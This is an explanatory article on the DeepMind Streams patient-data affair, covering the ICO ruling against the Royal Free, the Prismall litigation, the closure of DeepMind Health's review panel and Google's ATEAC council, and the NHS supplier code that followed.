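# Lessons of the DeepMind Streams Affair for AI Ethics Oversight and Data Governance

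## What went wrong in the Streams data deal?

Streams was a mobile app that warned hospital doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. DeepMind, a Google-owned artificial intelligence company in London, built it for the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of north London hospitals in Britain's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS). In late 2015, while the app was in development, the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients without telling the patients. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the law.

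Streams used a standard NHS decision tree, not AI. It compared a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, with earlier readings, and sent an alert to a clinician's phone if the change was large enough. The app also showed the patient's test results and history, which staff previously had to collect from several systems.

The affair became a reference point for AI governance largely because DeepMind, which built the app, specialised in machine learning, software that learns patterns from large bodies of data. Its first contract with the trust allowed the data to be used for far more than kidney alerts. The company had also appointed an unpaid panel of outsiders to review its health work, but the panel ended when Google took over the health unit.

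### From the 2015 agreement to the 2017 ruling

The High Court judge Heather Williams (2023) set out the fullest chronology in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, a former patient's claim against Google and DeepMind. Much of it is based on statements for the defence by Cían Hughes, a doctor central to developing Streams. Hughes had worked on an earlier kidney-alert system at University College London. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the Royal Free approached DeepMind for a new one.

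On 29 September 2015 the trust made an information sharing agreement with Google UK for a project named Patient Rescue. The clause that covered kidney alerts also covered "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" for many conditions and organs. The agreement included five years of archived records and a continuing live feed. A record could include a patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, admissions and discharges, test results, and sometimes free-text notes by hospital staff.

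In October 2015 the trust redirected to DeepMind a data feed that had been going to the university, and sent the archive in one bulk transfer. Much of the older data was unusable, so DeepMind received up to four years of archived records instead of five. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), the best-known critique of the deal, gives a slightly later start date for the flow, 18 November. Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that nobody had asked the patients for consent, told them of the transfer or given them a chance to opt out.

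DeepMind announced its work with the trust on 24 February 2016 but did not mention the volume or kind of data it held. *New Scientist* revealed both on 29 April. Google responded that it was building only a kidney app and would not use the full scope of the agreement.

Other documents made this assurance harder to accept. In October 2015 Google and DeepMind had asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration, and the committee had agreed. A January 2016 memorandum, released through a freedom of information request, described a broad partnership and listed further products, including real-time prediction of death and readmission. Google said in court that it never pursued the wider project and used the patient data only for Streams. Williams found nothing in the evidence to contradict this. The documents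 therefore show that the companies had permission and plans to go beyond Streams, but not that they used the records to do so.

The campaign group medConfidential, which later published *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), complained to the ICO in June 2016. On 10 November 2016 the trust ended the first agreement and signed two new ones with DeepMind, covering services and information processing, as the list of documents in the National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) confirms. Streams went live early in 2017, and the ICO issued its ruling on 3 July.

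### Why testing the app was not direct care

NHS staff may share a patient's records without asking the patient when the sharing is for direct care, meaning that patient's own treatment. Under the rules, consent is implied because someone who comes in with chest pain expects the nurse to see what the doctor wrote. For most other uses of identifiable records, a hospital needs explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, a procedure for cases where asking everyone is impractical. The Royal Free obtained neither and relied on the claim that DeepMind's work with the records was direct care.

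Dame Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised the health system on confidentiality, rejected that claim in a letter to the trust, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). She argued that developing a new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will be used to provide it. She also argued that implied consent is valid only where the use of the data fits patients' reasonable expectations, and she and her advisers did not believe it did here.

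Caldicott wrote again in February 2017, and the letter reached the press that May (Digital Health, *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott*, 2017). This time she gave a more practical reason. Clinicians could not rely on Streams while it was being tested, so any help it gave to patients was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". The Royal Free London trust replied that hospitals routinely test new systems with real data and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott had already accepted the need for safety testing but disputed the legal basis for it.

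The ICO followed her reasoning. If the testing was not direct care, the trust did not have patients' implied consent. Without consent, it could not satisfy its duty of confidence to them, so the processing was unlawful and breached the first of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998. The ICO also found breaches of three other principles. The third forbids excessive data, and the regulator was not persuaded that a test required 1.6 million records. The sixth protects individuals' rights, and the seventh covers security, including the terms for hiring a contractor to handle data. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* traces these last two findings to patients' inability to object and to weaknesses in the 2015 contract.

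DeepMind's clinicians made a serious reply to criticism of the volume of data, in a complaint that *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) printed in full. Powles and Hodson had argued that as many as five-sixths of inpatients had no evident need for the app, because the trust itself estimated that kidney injury affects more than one in six. The clinicians responded that no hospital can predict who will develop the condition, which can affect even a fit 25-year-old with appendicitis, and that a doctor treating it needs the patient's history.

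For a working app, the clinicians seem to have the stronger argument, though Caldicott still doubted that even live use was proportionate. But the ICO was ruling on a test. According to Hughes, the developers worked with made-up records, and clinicians then compared the app's output with their ordinary practice for only about 200 to 300 patients. Google cited this as evidence that there had been little intrusion. It also means that DeepMind held well over a million records that nobody needed for the test, about 16 months before the app went live. Williams thought the timing was largely a matter of convenience.

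### Why the breach fell on the hospital

The 1998 Act placed its duties on the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. A data processor, which handles data only on a controller's instructions, had no direct duties under it. The 2015 agreement named the Royal Free as controller and the ICO treated DeepMind as a processor, so the ICO's finding was against the trust alone.

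Before the ruling, Powles and Hodson argued that a label in a contract could not settle whether DeepMind was only a data processor. DeepMind stored and structured the whole dataset using expertise the trust lacked, under a purpose clause broad enough to cover almost any illness. They cited an example from the ICO's guidance in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its vehicles. The rental firm sets the overall aim, but the tracking company decides what data to collect and how to analyse them, so it is more than a processor. By the same reasoning, DeepMind was arguably a joint controller.

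DeepMind replied that the trust alone decided which data to share, about whom, for what purpose and for how long. A processor may choose the technical means, and the agreement bound DeepMind to act on the trust's instructions. The two critics responded that the ICO had merely accepted DeepMind's description of itself. They also quoted Caldicott's office, which had seen elements of a controller-to-controller agreement in the contract.

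The clause on instructions rebuts the charge that nothing restrained DeepMind. It is weaker evidence of who set the purposes for using the data, because the agreement allowed so many. No court has decided who set them, since the later lawsuit concerned a different legal wrong.

### The undertaking, the four lessons and the audit

The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that is not itself a statutory sanction. According to the ICO's notice of the ruling, *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, and explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in those trials. It also had to complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit.

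The ICO could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 but did not. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. The trust could keep using the data in Streams. DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) conceded in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, published the day the ICO announced its findings, that the company had also made mistakes.

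For other hospitals the regulator published a blog post, the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*:

- **Privacy and innovation are compatible.** The shortcomings were avoidable, and the ICO expected the trust to correct them and continue its work.
- **Do not dive in too quickly.** A hospital should assess the privacy risks while it is planning a project. The Royal Free completed its assessment only after DeepMind had the data.
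- **New cloud technology does not have to be used to the full.** The ease of moving and processing a vast dataset is no reason to do it, particularly in a trial.
- **Know the law and follow it.** A hospital needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and should get advice on this as early as possible.

DeepMind had defended the timing of the assessment by arguing that the parties can judge a project's impact only once a contract has set its terms. That may justify waiting until the contract was signed to do the assessment, but it does not explain why the records were transferred before the assessment.

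The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and reported in May 2018. Linklaters' *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018) reports that the audit found the trust's use of Streams lawful, with room for improvement. The auditors also found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction. These findings covered the arrangements in force at the time of the audit, so they did not reverse the ICO's finding about 2015 and 2016.

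Linklaters did look back at the testing on one point, however, and concluded that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. It asked whether the disclosure would have troubled the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The ICO asked Caldicott about this approach, and she replied bluntly in the letter of the National Data Guardian (2018) that the patient's reasonable expectations should decide the matter. Linklaters had relied on a case from 2000 that concerned anonymised information and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, and she thought later cases had moved away from it.

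The ICO closed the matter in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns about current processing. But a month later, Caldicott repeated in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that implied consent had not been an appropriate basis for the original transfer.

### What DeepMind disputed in the critique

Powles and Hodson objected to more than the ICO could address. Besides the lack of consent, they complained that the public had to rely on corporate assurances, because the governing documents stayed private for months and no independent body had examined what DeepMind did with the data. They also asked who should profit, since in their view the trust had given one company a head start in building tools from a public service's records. They warned that Google and DeepMind might then gain a monopoly over health analytics, though they did not predict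 that this would happen.

DeepMind's May 2017 complaint listed 37 alleged inaccuracies and unsupported statements. Some are real disputes of fact, on which the company did fairly well. It said its engineers had developed Streams on simulated data, and evidence in the High Court later supported this. It denied having repurposed any records, and nothing has emerged to show that it did. It also pointed out that its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had spoken at the launch of alerts for other conditions such as sepsis, so its ambitions beyond kidney disease were not wholly hidden. The critics answered that they were objecting to the lack of adequate safeguards against DeepMind misusing data or Google gaining access to it, and had never alleged that either had happened.

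Many of the other items are labelled "factually incorrect" but concern what the law requires, such as whether holding a record in case a patient returns counts as direct care, or whether a hospital needs consent before it puts records into new software. The ICO and the National Data Guardian both agreed with the critics about direct care during testing, but the ICO agreed with DeepMind that it was a processor.

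On the argument about value and power, DeepMind agreed that the value of NHS datasets does not belong exclusively to the clinicians who make such deals, and said that no ownership had passed to it. It rejected the claim of a first-mover advantage because IBM, Microsoft and others had sold similar services to health systems for decades. The Royal Free had stopped using Streams by January 2023, so the app did not lead to lasting dominance there. These points do not settle what the NHS should receive when a company learns from its data, and the ICO's ruling did not cover that question.

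### *Prismall v Google* and the limits of redress

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win compensation for everyone in the dataset. He began a claim under data protection law in September 2021 and dropped it after the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, a case about the tracking of iPhone users. The court held that each person seeking compensation under the 1998 Act must prove financial loss, injury or distress. Prismall started again in April 2022 with a claim for misuse of private information, where courts can award damages for loss of control alone.

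He used a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of others who have "the same interest", so both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million needed a realistic claim. Because the action did not consider individual circumstances, the judge, Williams, had to imagine the weakest possible member of the class. She described someone who had attended hospital once, with no sensitive condition, and whose record contained little or nothing about the reason. This person had already made the same information public and was not upset by the transfer. Such a patient had no realistic prospect of showing a serious enough invasion of privacy, so in May 2023 Williams struck out the claim for everyone.

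In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) dismissed the appeal. They accepted that patients can normally expect privacy in their medical notes, but said there could be exceptions, such as a patient who posts online about a suspected broken leg and the painkiller the doctor prescribed. Google had also relied on press interviews in which Prismall and another patient spoke about their treatment for the public good. The judges called that argument unattractive from a company that had used patients' data commercially without their knowledge.

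The litigation also left the limits of direct care less clear than the regulator had made them. Williams disagreed with Caldicott about the 200 to 300 patients in the clinical tests. She counted the use of their records as direct care because their own doctors were treating them at the time. She thought one could realistically argue that the early bulk transfer, and storage for up to a year, fell outside direct care. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide the exact limits and declined to do so.

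Neither judgment cleared Google or DeepMind. Sharp and colleagues recorded that both sides agreed individual patients might still sue and win, subject to the time limits for bringing a claim. Most patients are unlikely to do so, because they would have to take on the cost of a lawsuit for what may be a modest award. A narrower group action was conceivable for patients whose X-ray records or blood tests had gone to DeepMind, but Prismall's barrister did not ask to continue on that basis. Google's barrister suggested that such a small class would not have been worth the expense.

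The judges added that representative claims for misuse of private information are "always going to be very difficult to bring", because the strength of each person's claim depends on individual facts. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) argues that the ruling probably ends such actions across information law. In *Lloyd*, the Supreme Court had suggested an alternative, a two-stage process that settles common questions of liability first and individual damages afterwards. Prismall's lawyers did not propose it, and it would be hard to apply where liability varies from patient to patient. England and Wales have no procedure designed for class actions, except for competition and consumer cases in a specialist tribunal.

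## Why did Google close DeepMind Health's review panel and its own ethics council?

Google gave different reasons for the two closures. It closed the review panel when it took over DeepMind Health, the unit the panel scrutinised. It closed the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), an AI ethics council for Google as a whole, in April 2019 after staff objected to one of its members. The first explanation is harder to assess because, five months before the takeover, the panel had asked whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if its owners decided otherwise.

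### How the review panel worked

DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, when it launched DeepMind Health. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder behind the health work, chose nine people with relevant expertise and a reputation for integrity. He wrote that he wanted critics who would "yell at us". The members elected Julian Huppert, a former MP, as chair.

The first annual report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes generous terms. Members were unpaid, to show their independence, and signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers needed some persuading. Members could speak freely to the press, choose what to investigate and hire experts without the company's approval. DeepMind provided £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside expertise. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and the company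 agreed to raise the budget. The panel's only duty was to publish an annual report.

DeepMind (2017) stressed that it had invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the media. The Science Media Centre, which arranges press briefings on science, dates the invitations to June 2016, two months after *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the Royal Free data transfer. DeepMind clearly planned the panel before the controversy, but it may have appointed the reviewers after the controversy began.

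The reviewers soon found weaknesses in their own arrangements. They called Suleyman's personal selection of members "ad hoc" and said that unpaid work on this scale was unsustainable. They thought payment by a foundation would be more independent, but preferred a modest payment from DeepMind because people might ask why a third party should save the company money. DeepMind agreed in its July 2017 reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), and set the payment at £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director.

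The second annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) lists the honorarium among the panel's new terms. The chair and a DeepMind Health representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers meant to publish outside the annual report, so that it could respond. The panel agreed to all of these terms. The notice requirement did not let DeepMind block publication, and newspapers often give the subjects of a story less notice. The appointment rule matters more because it put DeepMind's previously informal power to choose the reviewers in writing.

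### What the reviewers achieved and what they missed

The panel used its freedom to commission work that outsiders could not have done. It hired Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve to examine DeepMind's position on the Royal Free data, and gave him access to unredacted contracts. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, which the ICO also found that week. He saw no evidence that the company had broken its agreements with the trust or breached confidence, but he faulted it for doing too little to allay fears that Google would combine the records with its other data.

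The panel invited three companies to bid for the security tests and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks testing the app, the servers, the data centre and the connections between systems. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. DeepMind had dealt with them by the second report. Another consultancy, Hu-Tech, studied how clinicians used Streams. DeepMind then added a warning for loss of signal and replaced an ambiguous yes/no button that asked whether the clinician would see a patient.

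The panel's influence on contracts is less certain. DeepMind had already published lightly redacted agreements with three NHS trusts when the reviewers urged it to make publication a firm policy. It promised to publish all later NHS contracts, and then published its agreement with Yeovil District Hospital.

Patient engagement changed most. In 2017 the reviewers had criticised the lack of work with the public, especially about the link to Google. A year later DeepMind Health had a group of more than 50 patients and carers and had held a day-long summit on the values it should follow. Simon Denegri, a specialist in public involvement whom the panel commissioned, thought the company was now a leader in its field. The reviewers agreed but still found the group not diverse enough. They objected that DeepMind paid participants in shop vouchers, which put the poorest at a disadvantage. They also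 found its public explanation of its relationship with Google as inadequate as before.

None of this addressed the central failure in the Streams deal. The reviewers said they had no role in judging the Royal Free, and after their lawyer concluded that the trust was legally responsible, they declined to comment further on the use of patient data in testing. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the report "answers none of the obvious questions" about unlawful copying of data. That is unfair to the legal opinion, which did address DeepMind's liability. But because the panel examined only DeepMind, it could not judge whether the arrangement as a whole had been right.

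One reviewer also appeared to misunderstand Streams at the press briefing for the first report. Quartz reported that Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist on the panel, told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. Streams used no AI, and a DeepMind representative later said that Burbidge may have misspoken. The panel's written report was correct on this point, so her remark is weak evidence of problems with its investigation.

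Burbidge gave a more damaging answer when she was next asked how DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free data had changed. She said the panel had not discussed this with the company. Huppert offered only his interpretation, that DeepMind had stepped back from AI after discovering the poor state of NHS data. Yet the 2015 ethics application and the broad memorandum of January 2016 had made DeepMind's intentions one of the main causes of suspicion, and the panel was in a position to ask about them. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, told Quartz that DeepMind should add a data protection specialist to the panel, which had none. Three new members joined in 2018, including David Lock, a senior barrister.

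### The question about Alphabet

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel examined DeepMind Health's business model. The unit was then charging hospitals little or nothing; TechCrunch later reported that Streams was essentially free to them for the first five years. The reviewers wanted to know how the unit would eventually make money. They had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they had read restricted such uses. But DeepMind Health had not settled on a business model, and the reviewers thought that its silence on the subject would encourage people to suspect it was hiding one.

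They then raised the problem of control. DeepMind Health belonged to DeepMind, which belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The law would bind any future management, but the unit had also made voluntary commitments that went further, and the reviewers asked whether a new chief executive or an instruction from Alphabet could end them. They made three recommendations:

- DeepMind Health should be transparent about its business model.
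- It should specify how it would work with other parts of Alphabet, and what data it could ever transfer to them.
- It should look for ways to make its public commitments reliable after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where they were not legally binding.

The reviewers gave an example of how unclear a commitment could be. DeepMind's website said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud service. Although the panel considered that service secure and saw no threat to patients, it wanted the company to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

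Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon who worked on Streams, replied for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He wrote that the business model was still in development and would depend partly on the benefits to hospitals. On control, he pointed to the contracts, which let DeepMind use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. This was a fair answer about data, but it did not address the third recommendation, which concerned voluntary commitments that no contract covered, including the panel itself.

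### The move to Google and the end of the panel

On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wanted the app to become an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere, and argued that Google had the scale and experience to do it. The whole health unit, with more than 100 staff and partnerships with ten NHS hospitals, was to move, while DeepMind would concentrate on research.

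Julia Powles, co-author of the best-known critique of the original deal, called the move "trust demolition" in the BBC's *Google accused of 'trust demolition' over health app*. She said DeepMind had promised never to connect identifiable health data to Google and was now doing so. DeepMind replied that the move did not affect the hospitals' control of the data.

Both statements can be true, because they concern different things. In 2016 Suleyman had pledged that no patient record would be "linked or associated" with a Google account, product or service, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* noted after the announcement. There is no evidence that anyone linked the records to people's Google accounts. But once Streams became a Google product, its records were associated with one in the ordinary sense of the word. That part of the pledge therefore no longer held after the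 move, although the legal restrictions on using the data still applied.

The hospitals also had a choice, but patients and the panel had no comparable power of consent. DeepMind Health did not formally join Google until September 2019, and DeepMind said the delay was because partners needed time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. The Royal Free London trust signed new agreements with Google Health UK to replace its existing ones. Imperial College Healthcare and Taunton and Somerset also stayed. DeepMind did not name Yeovil, which had signed a contract for Streams, among the continuing partners.

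On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to be right for a global effort. This is a stronger reason to change the panel's membership or remit than to abolish it, since the same London team would keep handling the same NHS patients' records and the spokesperson named no replacement.

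Huppert, who had stepped down as chair under the panel's term limit, was less worried than Powles. In a Financial Times report that BIIA reposted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, he said he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously because the hospitals remained in control. Powles told the newspaper that the promise about Google had been meaningless without a contract behind it, which is close to the point the panel had made under Huppert in June.

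In April 2019 The Wall Street Journal described a less orderly end to the panel, with disputes over its access to information, its authority and its independence. The reported dispute over access fits poorly with what the reviewers had published. In 2017 they described "almost unfettered access" and said DeepMind had been very open with them. In 2018 they wrote of "broad access" and detailed conversations about the business model. They had seen unredacted contracts and sent security analysts into the data centre.

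These statements deserve weight because the members had no secrecy agreement and were free to complain. But they date from before the takeover, so they cannot rule out a later quarrel. Good access to contracts and servers also did not mean good access to Alphabet's plans, about which the reviewers were still asking basic questions in June 2018. The newspaper's account is easier to accept on the panel's authority and independence. The panel could publish criticism but could not compel DeepMind to act on it, and it needed the company's approval for funding and new members.

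These disputes may not have caused the closure. The transfer to Google would have been enough to end a panel attached to DeepMind Health, and the available evidence does not show that Google moved the unit to escape its reviewers. The disputes may have made the company less inclined to set up a replacement panel.

It is also uncertain exactly when the panel ended. Research Professional News reported in November 2018 that it would be shut down, and it no longer existed when the Journal published its account in April 2019. The reviewers had promised a further report on the lessons of their work, but it is unclear whether they published one.

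Business Insider reported on 27 August 2021, in *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021), that Google was withdrawing the app, less than three years after the company had cited its global future as grounds for ending the panel. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using it. Google had chosen to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records that it was piloting in American hospitals. The Royal Free, whose five-year partnership was nearly over, kept using Streams for a while but had stopped by January 2023.

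### ATEAC, the council that never met

Google announced its ethics council, ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. It asked eight outsiders to advise on issues such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms, and to help it apply the AI principles it had adopted in 2018 after staff protested against a military contract. The council was to meet four times a year.

Within a week one member had declined the invitation, as Time reported, and employees were petitioning to remove another, Kay Coles James, over her positions on gay and transgender people. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April Google cancelled the council, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways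 to get outside opinions.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on Google's ethics council, thought its closure was a real loss. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, she wrote that the council was only weeks away from its first meeting, where it would have spent a full day testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition. She found the Google staff she spoke to deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. She argued that large technology companies have to set policies before the law arrives, and that Google had deliberately picked people who would speak bluntly but also listen and change their minds. Her account is good evidence that some people at Google wanted the advice, but it doesn't show whether the company would have followed it.

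MIT Technology Review asked experts what Google should do next. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted companies to publish how they choose board members and to give boards real oversight authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that a board must be able to refuse projects. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that ATEAC had only one philosopher. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change so quickly.

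Other contributors thought better design would not help. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University preferred to strengthen a company's opponents, because friendly in-house boards can serve as cover. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, could not imagine any such board blocking what the market demanded.

### How far the comparison holds

The two closures have little in common as explanations of why ethics boards fail, although critics of corporate self-regulation often treat them as a single story about Google. Google closed ATEAC after a revolt over its membership, before the council had done any work, so the closure offers no evidence about how well outside advisers can restrain a company. The DeepMind panel worked for more than two years, and its members provoked no similar revolt. Its record, which can be judged from two substantial reports, shows that outsiders with a budget and the right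 to speak can improve a company's security, design and dealings with patients.

The panel also met several of the demands that experts later made of ATEAC. It had published terms, its own budget and freedom to criticise, though it could not refuse a project. None of this protected it when Google reorganised the business. A veto over projects would not have protected it either, because a company can end a board's veto by dissolving the board. The experts in MIT Technology Review discussed who should sit on a board and what it should be allowed to decide, but none proposed limiting the company's right to close it. The DeepMind reviewers had come closer to addressing this problem in June 2018, when they asked for commitments that DeepMind's owners could not override.

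## How far did the affair change NHS policy on patient data?

The Streams deal shaped how Parliament discussed NHS data in 2018, and that September the health department published a code of conduct for technology suppliers. The code dealt with most of the deal's faults, but it was voluntary, and there is little direct evidence that Streams prompted it. The binding changes of the period had other causes.

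### The distrust left by care.data

The NHS had lost public confidence over data before the Streams affair. Its care.data scheme was meant to pool GP records so that researchers could look for better treatments. Many patients and doctors objected to how it handled consent and how the data might be used, and the government scrapped it in 2016, the year the Royal Free transfer became public.

Caldicott had meanwhile proposed stricter rules on consent and a clearer way to opt out. This led to the national data opt-out, which lets patients refuse the use of their confidential records for research and planning. It is probably the most concrete reform of the period, but it was a response to care.data rather than Streams. It would not have stopped the Streams transfer, because the Royal Free classed the transfer as direct care, which the opt-out does not cover.

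### What Parliament made of the deal

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) records DeepMind's Dominic King answering questions about the deal on 16 January 2018, during an inquiry into the use of algorithms in decision-making. The committee's chair, Norman Lamb, asked whether a deal for 1.6 million identifiable records could ever be right without patients' consent. King said that DeepMind would "take our share of blame" for the failings, and that patients had a right to know how their data were used. But he described the project as direct care, for which hospitals do not normally ask patients to opt in or out. Six months earlier, the ICO had rejected that description of the testing.

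Another member, Darren Jones, asked whether the Royal Free should have given DeepMind its data for free. King replied that Streams was a service like those that hundreds of software companies provide to the NHS, and that DeepMind was not using the records to develop algorithms for sale. He contrasted Streams with DeepMind's research at Moorfields Eye Hospital, where the hospital would get free use of any eventual product and a cleaned-up set of eye scans to share with other researchers. DeepMind had also discussed sharing revenue with its research partners.

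King's distinction is fair, but the first Streams contract allowed much more than a kidney app, so the trust had reason to negotiate over the wider uses too. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, thought the trust had been "seduced by the algorithm". He told the committee that public bodies hold the power in such negotiations and should use it, according to UKAuthority's *Statistics chief tells MPs that public bodies show a ‘lack of confidence’*.

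The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up this point in its May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*. It wanted the government to negotiate for better services and transparency, and "not simply accept what the developers offer" in return for data. The committee called this urgent because public bodies were already making deals without comprehensive national guidance. It also repeated a common confusion about Streams when it described DeepMind spending months preparing data for an algorithm to diagnose kidney disease. King's example had been the eye scans at Moorfields.

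The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee addressed the affair more directly in *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, which gave the Royal Free deal its own box. The committee correctly stated that the app used no AI, but thought that DeepMind's involvement had "highlighted some of the potential issues" with using patient data to develop technology. It also repeated the phrase "Royal Free Hospital/DeepMind fiasco" from medConfidential, one of its witnesses.

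Doteveryone, a think tank, told the Lords that the case showed public bodies lacked competence in negotiating with companies and were giving valuable data away for free. But by the Lords' own account, the Royal Free received five years' free use of Streams in exchange for testing it. Huppert, then chair of the review panel, called the wider system "very chaotic", with different trusts using different providers and little scrutiny of those with low standards.

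The House of Lords AI Select Committee wrote that "there must be no repeat of the controversy" (quoted in National Health Executive, *Data-sharing framework needed this year to dodge another ‘DeepMind fiasco’*, 2018). The peers feared that another such case would hold back the use of AI in the NHS. They asked NHS England and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, to publish by the end of 2018 a framework for sharing patient data. NHS Digital told Digital Health (2018) that it had "nothing to add". medConfidential wrote in its *Response to the House of Lords AI Select Committee Report* that the peers had suggested nothing the NHS was not already doing.

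### What the 2018 code asked of suppliers

Lord O'Shaughnessy, a health minister, announced the first version of the code on 5 September 2018. The department invited comments and published a revised version in February 2019. Computer Weekly's *NHS AI code launched to set rules of engagement for tech firms* lists the ten principles in the revised code. Suppliers should:

1. understand users, their needs and the context;
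2. define the outcome and how the technology will contribute to it;
3. use data in line with the guidelines that apply to the purpose;
4. be fair, transparent and accountable about the data they use;
5. make use of open standards;
6. be transparent about the limitations of their data and algorithms;
7. show what type of algorithm they are developing, how they will validate it and how it will fit into care;
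8. generate evidence of effectiveness and value for money;
9. make security integral to the design;
10. define the commercial strategy.

In return, the government made five commitments, including simpler regulation and funding, better links between NHS computer systems, more room for experiments, and encouragement for the health service to adopt new technology. It also planned a kitemark to show buyers which digital products they could trust.

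Simmons & Simmons' *UK Government publishes draft Code of Conduct* (2018) describes the first version of the code in more detail, including the steps for privacy and contracts. The table matches these clauses to the faults of the Streams deal and to the closest of the twelve principles that DeepMind's review panel had published three months before the code.

| Fault in the Streams deal | Remedy in the code | Nearest principle of the review panel |
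|---|---|---|
| The purpose clause covered many illnesses besides kidney injury. | Define the intended outcome and the product's contribution to it. | No close equivalent |
| DeepMind received 1.6 million records for a test. | Use a proportionate dataset. | Protect privacy by design. |
| The contract was weak, and the privacy assessment came after the transfer. | Assess privacy risks, use the results in the data-sharing agreement, and allow time for legal advice. | Obey the letter and spirit of the law. |
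| Patients did not know about the transfer. | Be open and accountable about the data in use. | Be transparent about work and contracts, and engage with patients. |
| The trust's main return was free use of the app. | Share benefits fairly, and consider ownership of inventions, royalties, discounts or equity. | Ensure that the sources of the data benefit, and take no excessive profit. |

The code was most useful to trusts negotiating with technology companies. They had little guidance on what to ask for in return, compared with what they had on privacy, and the code listed what they could request. The Royal Free had broken privacy rules that already existed, and a voluntary document that repeated those rules could do little more than prompt hospitals to consider them earlier.

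The central legal mistake was the Royal Free's belief that testing the app was direct care, which led it to believe it was using the data properly. A principle that tells a supplier to follow the appropriate guidelines does not help much when a hospital has misjudged which guidelines apply.

### How the panel's principles differed

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel wrote its principles for any company in health technology and meant them to go beyond the law. They overlap with the code on transparency, security, evidence, and systems that work with other companies' products, but they also cover the company's conduct as a whole. Under these principles, a company should promote competition, obey the spirit of tax law, treat its employees well, and let them raise concerns without fear. It should also run public contracts on an "open book" basis as far as possible, so the customer can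 see the costs and profit.

The code was more demanding about the technology itself, and called for suppliers to explain their algorithms and the limits of their data. This mattered for the AI products the government hoped to attract, though it would have made little difference to Streams.

DeepMind had agreed that the panel would judge it against the twelve principles every year, and the panel's June 2018 report included the company's first self-assessment. The code had no comparable reviewer for each supplier, so the panel's version was stricter in that respect, but the annual reviews could continue only while the panel existed.

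### Did Streams lead to the code?

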